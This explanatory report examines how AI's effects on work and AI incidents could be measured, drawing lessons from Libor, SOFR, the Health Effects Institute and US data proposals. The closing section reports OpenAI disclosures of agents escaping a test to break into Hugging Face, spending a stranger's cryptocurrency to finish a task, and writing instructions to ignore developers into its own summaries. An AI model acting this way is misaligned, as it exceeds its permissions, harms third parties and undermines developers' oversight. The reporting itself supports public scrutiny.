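Now the bank whose honest answer is 2.10 says 2.00 instead. The two lowest answers are now both 2.00, so the calculation drops them, and the 2.02 that it had dropped before comes in:

(2.02 + 2.04 + 2.06 + 2.08) ÷ 4 = 2.05 percent

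Trimming excluded the false answer from the average, but the answer still lowered the rate by 0.02 points. An answer of 0.50 would have lowered it by no more, so trimming limits what one bank can achieve. It works less well against collusion. If the bank at 2.08 also submits 2.00, the rate falls to 2.03.

A bank that owes Libor on $10 billion for three months gains from even the smaller change:

$10 billion × 0.0002 × ¼ = $500,000

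Real panels had up to 18 banks, so one bank usually moved the average by less. But large banks held far bigger positions than this.

Banks had another reason to misstate their answers, because the association published each bank's answer every day. During the financial crisis, a high answer suggested that other banks thought the bank giving it might fail. Senior managers at Barclays worried about press comment on its answers, and less senior managers told staff to lower them. A trader might want the rate higher or lower depending on the day's position, but a bank afraid of looking weak always had a reason to answer low.

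### Fines and overturned convictions

Barclays was the first bank to settle. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's regulator, found at least 173 requests to the bank's submitters about dollar Libor between January 2005 and May 2009 (Mortgage Solutions, 2012). Eleven of the requests followed contact with traders outside the bank. Barclays had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009, and its compliance department failed to deal with the problem on three occasions when staff raised it.

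Wheatley found that nobody routinely compared the answers with actual loans, and for many currencies and loan lengths there were hardly any loans to compare. The panel banks also had a large role in the committee that supervised the rate, and the association did not disclose who sat on it. The New York Fed, part of the US central bank, had raised its concerns with the Bank of England in 2008 and suggested reforms, but nobody followed them up.

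The UK's Financial Services Authority fined Barclays £59.5 million in June 2012, reduced from £85 million because the bank settled early (*Final Notice*, 2012). US authorities added $360 million. UBS paid $1.5 billion that December, and Deutsche Bank paid $2.5 billion in 2015.

Prosecutions of individuals were less successful. Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, received a fourteen-year sentence in 2015 and served five and a half years. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction and that of Carlo Palombo, who had been convicted over Euribor, the equivalent rate for the euro. 5SAH's *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025) explains that the trial judges had told juries that an answer influenced by trading interests was automatically not genuine. The juries should have decided whether the answer was genuine.

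The ruling exposes a weakness in any statistic that relies on estimates by interested parties, though it does not make the banks' conduct respectable. A hypothetical question may have several defensible answers, and a bank can pick the most profitable one. An AI company has similar discretion when it decides whether a conversation counts as automation or collaboration.

### A rate from completed loans

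Wheatley recommended keeping the survey, because a sudden replacement could have led to lawsuits over existing contracts. He wanted a new administrator, legal regulation, answers that banks could support with real transactions, and a three-month delay before individual banks' answers were published. He considered picking one answer at random from the middle of the range, so that no bank could know whether its own would count, but that would have made the rate more volatile.

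A new administrator took over and supervision improved, but banks were no longer making enough of the loans that Libor was meant to measure. According to the FCA, which replaced the Financial Services Authority, British regulators concluded in 2017 that too few transactions remained to support Libor for long. Most panels ended in 2021 and the last dollar panels in June 2023. Some rates continued for a time under a formula that did not use the banks' answers, and the last was published on September 30, 2024.

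The recommended replacement for dollar Libor was the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which the New York Fed has published since April 2018. It covers overnight loans that borrowers secure with US government debt. The New York Fed ranks completed loans by interest rate and takes the rate on the middle dollar, rather than averaging opinions. If lenders supply $10 billion at 4.0 percent, $30 billion at 4.1 percent and $20 billion at 4.3 percent, the middle of the $60 billion falls in the second group, so the rate is 4.1 percent. Anyone who wanted to shift it would have to borrow or lend huge sums at unfavorable rates. In SOFR's first three months the underlying loans averaged about $800 billion a day, according to the Association of Corporate Treasurers' *SOFR*.

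The loan records come from a clearing bank and from systems that settle the trades, and officials collect them under supervisory powers, according to the New York Fed's *Request for Public Comment on Proposed Modifications* (2024). New York Fed staff may exclude a loan that looks like an error, but two people must approve each exclusion and a committee reviews it. Staff who produce the rate may not hold investments directly tied to it. The New York Fed's *Statement of Compliance with the IOSCO Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2026) describes these rules, and its own audit group found that it follows them. A finding from an outside auditor would be more convincing, though the Federal Reserve Board in Washington also oversees the work.

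When regulators replaced Libor with SOFR, they gained a rate that people could check but gave up measuring what Libor was supposed to measure, which is how much banks pay for unsecured loans that last weeks or months. Measuring AI involves a similar trade-off. Ramp's payment records are much harder to fake than a classifier's label for a conversation, but they can't show what the buyer used the AI for.

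### An institute that carmakers and their regulator share

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) came out of a conflict between American carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A 1977 law required the carmakers to test the health effects of their vehicles' emissions, but the two sides distrusted each other's science. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) describes how the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed on a joint institute, which opened in 1980. Greenbaum wrote this account while president of HEI.

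The EPA and the vehicle industry usually each pay about half of the Health Effects Institute's budget. Both must accept the members of the board, but the board appoints two scientific committees without the funders' approval. The Research Committee chooses studies by open competition, and a separate Review Committee examines the finished work and publishes a commentary alongside it. The institute publishes results whichever side they favor and, like the National Bureau of Economic Research, takes no position on policy.

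The Health Effects Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies* bar employees of the sponsors from sitting on either committee. They may comment on a draft call for proposals, but may not apply for the money or help decide who gets it. Sponsors do, however, help set the research agenda, and their employees may join a visit to a laboratory or review some special reports if they have the right expertise. A company could therefore steer the institute toward questions that suit it, but would find it much harder to suppress the findings.

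### The reanalysis of two air pollution studies

The institute faced its hardest test after 1997, when the EPA set its first limits on fine particles (smaller than 2.5 micrometers). The agency relied partly on two studies. Harvard's Six Cities study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society's study of 552,138 adults in 154 cities found an equivalent difference of 17 percent.

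Industry representatives and members of Congress questioned the results, and some demanded the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard and the Cancer Society asked the institute to organize a reanalysis and agreed to open their records to a team it chose. A panel of experts selected Daniel Krewski's team at the University of Ottawa through a competition, and separate reviewers examined the team's work.

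Krewski's team began by auditing a sample of the original records and repeating the calculations. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) gives the results as relative risks, where 1.26 means a death rate 26 percent higher:

| Study | Original result | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 1.17 | 1.18 |

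The audit found a few coding errors, which made no material difference. The team couldn't audit the Cancer Society's pollution measurements, so it built a new set from historical records and got essentially the same results.

Repeating the calculations could not settle whether something other than particles might explain the deaths, as critics had argued, so the team also tried many other models. Adding physical activity, lung function or marital status hardly changed the findings. Allowing for sulfur dioxide or for similarities between neighboring cities weakened the link between particles and deaths. Accounting for the decline in particles during the Six Cities study reduced the association substantially, though it remained positive and statistically significant. The link also appeared stronger among people who had not finished high school.

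Krewski's team supported the original studies but concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the deaths, so the EPA did not get everything it might have wanted. The industry had partly funded an inquiry that did not overturn the main evidence for stricter rules. The institute's funding rules helped make the inquiry credible, but access to the confidential records mattered just as much, because the team could not have checked the calculations without it.

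### The institute's funding in 2025

The Health Effects Institute's revenue in the year to June 2025 was $13.3 million, of which the EPA supplied $7.4 million and industry $5.3 million, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Most of the EPA's money paid for research on oil and gas development. The EPA's grants for the institute's air pollution program fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in a year. The institute spent about $2.5 million more than it received, which left it with net assets of $5.9 million, enough to cover at most two more losses of that size.

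In September 2025 the EPA awarded the Health Effects Institute another $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov. That averages $3 million a year, which is less than the air pollution program received in 2024 but gives the institute some security until August 2030. Two dozen vehicle and engine makers are also listed as sponsors. A jointly funded institute needs both sides to keep paying. If the EPA withdrew, the public would see a body funded by polluters, even if the committee rules stayed the same.

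### Where the designs differ

| | Libor before the reforms | SOFR | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data | Panel banks, voluntarily | A clearing bank and the systems that settle the trades, under supervisory powers | Researchers who win funding |
| Can anyone check them? | Rarely, since many rates had few loans behind them | Yes, against completed loans | Yes, because the institute has access to the underlying data |
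| Who appoints the overseers | The banks' trade association | The New York Fed | A board that both sponsors accept |
| Who can block publication | No single bank, but any bank could leave the panel | The New York Fed | The institute's board, but no sponsor |

Libor met some of the usual tests of good practice. It appeared on schedule, and anyone could see each bank's answer. These practices didn't help much, because the public had no records to check the answers against.

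The institute's success is also a limited guide to AI. Carmakers pay for its research, but the disputed health records belonged to Harvard and the Cancer Society. In a consortium that measures AI use, AI companies would probably supply both the money and the data, as the Libor banks did.

### What the AI groups measure

MLCommons is the closest of the existing AI groups to a measuring body. It is a nonprofit whose members include chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers and universities, and they write the rules in working groups. Its best-known product, MLPerf, measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Companies run the tests on their own machines and submit their code with the results. Competitors can examine the code before publication, whereas Libor banks could not examine one another's loans.

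In December 2024 MLCommons also released AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots on their answers to prompts about twelve kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons keeps some prompts secret so that developers can't prepare their models for them. Both products measure how systems perform in a test, so they can't show how many people use AI or whether anyone loses a job because of it.

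The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The companies fund it, and their representatives govern it. It publishes guidance on testing and securing the most capable models. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That is the closest these companies have come to pooling data, but the information is for preventing attacks, not for public statistics.

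The Partnership on AI has the broadest membership of the three. Large technology companies started it in 2016, and more than a hundred organizations have joined, including universities, news organizations and charities. Its board includes both company representatives and outsiders. It mostly writes guidelines, for example on synthetic media and on AI's effects on workers, and collects accounts of how organizations apply them. Membership gave the digital rights group Access Now no power to make companies disclose anything, and it resigned in October 2020 because it had not seen the partnership change its corporate members' behavior.

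None of the three is known to pool usage data across companies or to publish a regular series on AI's effects on work. An institute modeled on HEI could do both without publishing any conversations. Its researchers would run the same classifier on samples from Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT so that the companies' figures were comparable, check some of the labels by hand inside each company, and release only totals.

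Companies would still have an incentive to distort the data, as banks did with Libor during the financial crisis. A developer that searched carefully for requests to help with fraud would find more of them than a careless rival, and might look more dangerous. Publishing only a combined figure would reduce that incentive. But with three companies of known size, each could subtract its own numbers from the total and learn a good deal about the other two, so they might object to a combined figure as well.

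The larger obstacle is that companies don't have to join. Carmakers agreed to the Health Effects Institute after a law already required them to test their emissions, and the New York Fed gets its loan records through official powers. AI companies have made some separate data agreements with the US government, but a voluntary consortium couldn't make a member that disliked the results keep sharing data. ADP stopped sending its payroll records to the Federal Reserve without giving a public reason, and an AI company could do the same.

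## The US government's plans for official data on AI and work

Most of the US government's plans for new data on AI and work also rely on companies to volunteer it. By late 2026, 41 organizations had promised to share data and insights with the Labor Department. Congress had five bills on the subject, but only the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require companies to report regularly. The statistical agencies could also learn a good deal by adding questions to their existing surveys and linking records the government already holds.

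### The AI Workforce Research Hub

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Labor Department to study AI's effects on workers through a new AI Workforce Research Hub, with help from BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The plan calls for regular analyses and for scenarios that assume different levels of AI impact, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). Scenarios are useful because expectations differ widely. Some economists expect only modest effects on employment in the near term, while several AI developers warn of large ones within one to five years, according to GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*.

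In April 2026, nine months after the plan, the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, told FedScoop that the hub would open in "the coming months". That month the department and the National Science Foundation also agreed to research how AI is changing labor markets (Department of Labor, 2026). The department's later web page, *AI Workforce Hub*, lists the 41 partners but still describes the hub as a laboratory that will bring public and private data together.

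The partners hold useful records. LinkedIn, Indeed and Lightcast have data on job advertisements or careers, Ramp has data on payments for AI, and Walmart and PepsiCo are large employers. ADP and Anthropic are not on the list, although the best-known research on AI and young workers uses data from both. No labor unions are on the list either, though Stockton called them a "really important stakeholder".

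The hub's weakness is its lack of independence. Stockton wants it to become "the central source of truth" on AI and work, and his department planned the launch directly with the White House. The hub will also offer AI literacy material, according to GovCIO Media's *Labor Department's New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI*, so the same body will both promote AI skills and judge AI's effects. BLS has kept its figures separate from politicians' comments on them since 1963. The hub's page lists no release dates and does not identify who could delay or drop an analysis.

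### Agreements with technology companies

In August 2026 acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were among the companies sharing data with his department, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*. He wanted to learn how businesses use AI and how they expect adoption to develop. "The government does not have the data," he said. The companies have signed memorandums of understanding, which usually record intentions and are not binding like contracts. Sonderling promised to publish the findings, which would supplement BLS statistics.

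Neither he nor the hub's page has explained which records the companies will hand over, how often, for how long, or whether they may review the findings first. Those terms matter more than the number of partners. If a company supplies only finished percentages, BLS can't check them, but the government can do much more with a list of the businesses that buy the company's AI.

Goldschlag's proposal to match AI companies' business customers to official employment records depends on such a list. The Census Bureau already matches patent-holding companies to its employer records in much the same way. Goldschlag also wants AI companies to adopt a common method for classifying conversations by job task, with advice from the statistical agencies.

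Which office receives the data also matters, because the 2002 confidentiality law may not protect records that go to the department's policy staff instead of its statisticians. Sonderling already expects "more augmentation in jobs". He may well be right, but a statistician would be better placed to decide which company figures to publish.

The Federal Reserve is also looking for new data. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, has questioned whether traditional statistics can keep up with a changing economy, and in the summer of 2026 he set up a task force to find sources that give a more current picture. A year earlier, ADP had decided to stop sending payroll records to the Federal Reserve, so the task force has good reason to ask how long a supplier will commit to providing data.

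### What Congress asked the agencies to do

In the statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, Congress "encourages BLS to evaluate the impact of artificial intelligence on the economy", including job losses and job creation. The statement is not legally binding, and the passage on AI specifies no funding or deadline.

Nine U.S. senators from both parties quoted the passage in a March 5, 2026 letter to the Labor Department, BLS and the Census Bureau. They complained that federal data on AI lagged significantly behind private data. They asked for AI questions in the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, and for a new group of young people in the National Longitudinal Survey, which follows Americans through their lives. They also wanted the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) to collect data from employers on the occupations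 and pay of people they hire or lose, and on how many hires and layoffs result from AI.

Goldschlag's review covers most of these surveys, and each would leave something out:

| Survey | What it records now | What it could show about AI | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | AI use by firms, every two weeks | With regular extra questions, how firms use AI and whether it changes their need for workers | Reliable detail for small groups of firms, because few reply |
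| Annual Business Survey | AI use in some years, from 300,000 to 850,000 firms | With yearly questions, how AI use relates to a firm's other characteristics | Recent changes, because results are about two years old |
| Annual Integrated Economic Survey | Business activity and investment | Spending on AI, from the 2025 edition | Recent changes; in mid-2026 only the 2023 data were available |
| CPS | Work and unemployment in households | How many people use AI, and for which tasks | Small groups of workers, and employers' reasons for layoffs |
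| JOLTS | Openings, hires, quits and layoffs | Hires and layoffs at firms that use AI | Small occupations, even with an added question |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Jobs and pay by occupation, every year | Trends in occupations that other studies consider exposed to AI | AI use itself, and changes within a year |

The Census Bureau's extra questions of 2025–26 show what firms can usefully report. Among firms that used AI, 44 percent used it to help workers with their tasks, 10 percent used it to replace tasks, and 11 percent created new tasks. Of the firms that replaced tasks, 71 percent replaced only a small number. These answers describe how firms use AI, but they can't be turned into a number of jobs. JOLTS could provide one, because it already asks employers to count their hires and layoffs.

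Alexander Bick and his colleagues have surveyed workers about AI since 2024, with a few thousand replies in each round that year. In late 2024, about 27 percent of workers in the survey had used generative AI at work in the previous week. A CPS supplement that asked similar questions every year would have a much larger sample and would not depend on short grants.

### Records that the government already holds

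Goldschlag agrees with the senators that JOLTS should include questions about AI, but he thinks it is the wrong survey for collecting data on occupations. Any sample survey measures small groups imprecisely. Suppose one worker in a thousand is a programmer aged 22 to 25. A survey of 60,000 workers would include about 60 of them, and chance alone would typically move that count by about √60, or 8, from one sample to the next. If the real number of young programmers fell by 10 percent, the count would drop by only 6, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

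He would use the Quarterly Workforce Indicators instead. The Census Bureau compiles these from millions of state unemployment insurance records, which cover hires, departures and pay but not occupations. Occupations could be added from income tax returns, where people write them down, and researchers have shown how to extract them. States could also require employers to report occupations, as Washington State does. Using tax returns would require permission and careful checks of the matches, while collecting occupations from employers would require dozens of states to agree on a standard. The indicators appear about nine months late, which is slower than JOLTS but soon enough to show a decline over several years.

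Goldschlag would then link these records to the surveys in which firms report whether they use AI. Liya Palagashvili, a labor economist at the Mercatus Center, made the same recommendation to a Senate subcommittee in July 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). The linked data would show whether firms that use AI hire fewer young people than other firms, without asking managers to guess why. It would not prove that AI caused any difference, since firms that adopt AI may already have been growing faster or cutting staff.

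For faster results, Goldschlag suggests the National Directory of New Hires. Employers must report each new hire to their state within 20 days, and the states pass the reports on at least twice a month. Because AI's clearest apparent effect so far is slower hiring of young people, this may be the most useful record the government holds. He acknowledges that some of his proposals would require changes to data-sharing rules and others would need money.

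BLS is cutting back some of the detail that the senators wanted to expand. It is changing its state JOLTS figures from monthly to annual, according to a Census Bureau notice that Newsroom America reposted in September 2026. The Census Bureau was offering a webinar on using the Quarterly Workforce Indicators to follow state labor markets instead.

### The labor bureau's AI exposure categories

The Bureau of Labor Statistics took a more modest step on August 27, 2026, when it released *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) alongside its ten-year employment projections. The agency combined five outside sources to group occupations. Some sources estimate what AI could do in theory, and others, including data from Anthropic and Microsoft, record what people have used it for.

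The categories rank occupations against one another and do not measure exposure on a fixed scale. If AI became able to do twice as much in every occupation, no occupation would change category. The categories therefore can't show whether overall exposure is growing, and BLS warns that they do not predict adoption or the replacement of workers. They also don't distinguish automation from augmentation.

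The theoretical sources assume AI abilities from mid-2023 or earlier, more than three years before BLS published the categories. They also treat each job as a set of separate tasks. If AI halves the time a building inspector spends on reports, but the inspector still has to visit every site, the number of inspections may hardly change. BLS states these limits plainly, which makes the categories easier to use responsibly than most exposure scores.

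Official status may still give the underlying company data more authority than they deserve. Anthropic's choices about how to label conversations now affect a federal classification, and state agencies have begun to build on it. California's Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, is working to combine the state's job data with exposure measures of this kind.

### Five bills

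None of the five bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Bill and main sponsors | Who would supply the data | What the data would cover | Publication | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce Transparency Act (Warner, Budd) | AI providers and their business customers, if they choose | AI use by type of task, place, age group and period | Public database and yearly report to Congress | Sent to a Senate committee, April 2026 |
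| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Warner, Hawley) | Major companies and federal agencies, by law | Layoffs, hires, unfilled jobs and retraining substantially due to AI | Quarterly reports with the underlying data | Introduced, November 2025 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (Banks, Hickenlooper) | Surveys, and companies that volunteer; employers by law in some layoffs | Moves between occupations, AI adoption, AI's part in layoffs | Trial statistics, and notices to employees | Senate subcommittee hearing, July 2026 |
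| AI DATA Act (Kelly, Banks, Young) | Households and firms in government surveys | Job turnover by occupation, use of time, careers, AI adoption | Monthly, quarterly or yearly, depending on the survey | Senate bill, June 2026 |
| AWARE Act (Walberg) | Whomever BLS decides to ask | AI use at work | No new schedule | House draft, June 2026 |

Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked the Senate subcommittee for common definitions so that people could "compare apples to apples". Four of the bills refer to the definition of AI in the same 2020 law, which helps a little. But survey respondents answer the question as it is worded on the form, and the Census Bureau's experience shows how much a few words can change the result.

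### The case for and against voluntary reporting

The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* would give the task to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, working with the Census Bureau. The Labor Department would set the task categories by regulation after public comment, so companies would no longer each sort conversations in their own way. Companies could submit only data at least 91 days old, although a first submission could include two years of past data. The bill would also set up a working group to improve public data that combine age and occupation.

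Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the Warner-Budd bill, according to *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (Office of Senator Mark R. Warner, 2026). OpenAI's Chan Park said the data would let officials base decisions on "evidence rather than speculation". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, called for further steps after the bill. The strongest practical argument for the bill is that companies can start sharing data without a long fight over what the government may demand.

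But the companies have good reason to like its terms. They could submit nothing, and no federal agency could hold that against them. The public could not obtain their submissions under the Freedom of Information Act. The department could ask a court to act only against a knowing and willful misrepresentation, so a company that sorted its conversations carelessly would face no penalty.

The bill also excludes anything a company has "contractually defined as confidential". AI companies help write those contracts, and large business customers usually insist on confidentiality. The database could therefore contain many conversations from personal accounts but little about the businesses where AI might be replacing workers. It would not cover layoffs or hiring.

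The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing* warns that voluntary data could be biased if participating firms differ from others, or if firms with the most sensitive results stay away. The warning comes from a business membership organization, which is not a natural supporter of compulsory reporting.

Consider three developers that report the share of their users who use AI for work:

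| Developer | Share of all users | Share of its users who use AI for work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 60% |
| C | 20% | 20% |

With all three reporting, the government publishes the correct figure:

0.50 × 30 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.20 × 20 = 37 percent

Then B withdraws, perhaps because its customers dislike the publicity. The government can only average the other two, which have 70 percent of users between them:

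(0.50 × 30 + 0.20 × 20) ÷ 0.70 = about 27 percent

Work-related use appears to have fallen by a quarter, though nobody has changed their behavior. The government could avoid this false drop by recalculating the earlier figure without B, which would give 27 percent for both periods. The trend would then be correct for A and C, but readers would get no new information about B, whose users rely on AI most for work.

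Even that repair has a problem, because the bill forbids the department to attribute data to any participant. If A knows the size of both companies, it can work out C's answer from the published figure:

(0.27 × 70 − 0.30 × 50) ÷ 20 = about 20 percent

The department might then have to withhold the figure. It could reduce this risk by requiring companies to give several months' notice before leaving and by publishing the share of users that the data cover, but the bill includes neither rule.

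### Compulsory reports and permanent surveys

The Clarity Act would not let the companies it covers opt out of reporting, but it would require them to decide which job changes are "substantially" due to AI. Suppose a bank introduces a chatbot, loses a large client and closes a call center in the same month. Its managers could honestly attribute most of the lost jobs to AI, or very few. They might also blame AI to impress investors, or leave it out to avoid criticism. The Conference Board doubts that better data would settle whether AI caused such a change or was only part of a wider reorganization.

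Unfilled jobs are even harder to count, because a firm may never record its decision not to hire. But the Clarity Act is right to include them, because a report on layoffs alone would miss the slower hiring of young workers.

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act's one compulsory rule for employers would not apply to a firm that simply stopped hiring graduates. Federal law already requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give notice before a mass layoff, and the bill would make them tell employees if AI was a substantial factor. The Office of Senator John Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, Banks, Hassan, Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Better Forecast AI's Impact* (2025) lists the bill's other provisions, which include a trial series on workers' moves between occupations, better access to federal data for researchers, prize competitions and authority to hire AI experts. The bill would also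 write the Research Hub into law, which would make it harder for a later administration to close.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act*, or AI DATA Act, relies on surveys. It would require a monthly survey of job turnover by industry, occupation and area, which conflicts with BLS's decision to publish state turnover figures only once a year. It would also require a new group of people for long-term study every ten years. Such a study could test a concern that Justin Heck of the advocacy group Opportunity@Work raised at the July hearing, that AI may take over the demanding tasks through which workers learn to become supervisors. A study that began with 18-year-olds in 2028 would not reach them at 30 until 2040, but a monthly survey might not test his concern at all.

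Some of the bill's other terms would do less for continuity. Its rules for collecting AI adoption data through the Census survey would expire after ten years, as would its requirement for a yearly report on AI and work. The bill authorizes "such sums as may be necessary", but Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

Representative Tim Walberg, who chairs the House committee on education and the workforce, proposes the most direct approach in his *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act* (2026), or AWARE Act. It would add AI use to the subjects listed in the 1913 law that created the Labor Department and give BLS 18 months to begin collecting the statistics. The duty would not expire. BLS's statisticians would choose the method, which protects their independence better than detailed instructions from Congress would. But the draft provides no money, and BLS has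 lost at least a fifth of its staff, so it might have to move staff from an existing series to start the new one.

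## Counting AI incidents and reviewing the evidence across borders

Unlike a survey of AI use, a count of AI's harms depends on who notices and reports them, so it mixes several quantities:

reported incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that someone notices and reports

Suppose people use AI a million times in a year, one use in 1,000 does harm, and 2 percent of the harms are reported. The incident count is 20. The next year people use AI four million times, one use in 2,000 does harm, and 5 percent of the harms are reported because journalists have become interested. The count is now 100, five times as high, although each use is half as likely to do harm.

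Aviation largely avoids this problem. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI harms, aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Airlines record the miles, and fatal crashes rarely go unnoticed. Nobody records the total use of AI, and someone wrongly denied a loan by an algorithm may never learn that AI was involved.

### A volunteer database and a news monitor

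The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on volunteers. The database held more than 1,200 incidents in November 2025, according to Virginia Commonwealth University (2025). Anyone may submit a news article, court filing or other public document, and an editor decides whether it describes an incident.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which AI allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI, but they don't investigate whether every allegation is true. An event counts as near harm if, for example, a scammer uses a cloned voice and a bank employee stops the victim from sending money. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on usually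 doesn't count. A campaign of fake videos may be one incident or several, depending on whether editors think a particular video deserves its own record.

Atherton and McGregor expect the database to contain too many events from rich countries, prominent companies and English-language news, and too few from inside private organizations. They warn against presenting its counts as safety rates without a measure of how much people use each system. A company's total can also change when editors merge two records for the same company.

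The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated count. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models from OpenAI sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. An incident is an event that caused actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard is one that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD doesn't verify the articles, and it doesn't take submissions yet, though it is developing a process for open submissions.

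The hazard category is broad. When OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks, the OECD recorded this as a hazard on the grounds that weaker oversight made future harm more likely (*OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, 2026). That may be true, but it is strange to count a company reorganization in the same total as injuries.

The software also affects the total because it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that the software will probably misclassify later articles as a separate event, so a scandal could be counted twice if a court case brings it back into the news. The OECD's page gives the monitor's output as around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

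Incident counts can differ more because of how they are compiled than because of what happened. The OECD monitor has listed workers as affected parties in 600 incidents, while researchers could assemble only 57 labor-related incidents from the AI Incident Database. News counts are better suited to showing which kinds of harm get attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, for example, sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage.

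### Legal duties in the EU and California

A law can require companies to report AI incidents they know about. The European Union's AI Act contains two such requirements, with different start dates.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but ten for a death and two for the most serious disruptions. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes the draft guidance, which presents the reports as an early warning for authorities.

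This duty was due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. According to slides from the Council of the EU, the article defining high-risk systems does not apply in the meantime either, so Article 73 does not yet bind anyone.

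Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to warn an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, but only if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic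 risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

| Count | What qualifies | Who submits | Status in December 2026 | Main reason the total is not a rate |
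|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Anyone, with editors deciding | Running | Depends on publicity and editors' decisions |
| OECD monitor | Harm, or an event that could plausibly lead to it | Nobody; software reads the news | Running | Depends on news coverage and software |
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious harm or breach of rights | Providers | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers must notice the harm and link it to their system |
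| EU, most capable general models | Serious incidents | Developers | In force | Few developers, and no count of uses |
| California | Critical safety incidents | Developers and members of the public | In force; yearly summaries due from 2027 | The threshold is so high that a bad year could produce a total of zero |

### OpenAI reports on itself

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then set up a public page for cases in which its models had acted without authorization. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the page listed 19 cases by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, on June 26, a model found a stranger's cryptocurrency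 wallet and spent money from it to complete a task. OpenAI did not discover this until September.

The count of 19 is hard to interpret because the cases differ so much in size. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that in one case a model put instructions to ignore its developers into 27 summaries of its own work. Another case combined uploads to public websites in October and January, which may be why Forlini dates the earliest case to January while Fried and Sabin date it to October.

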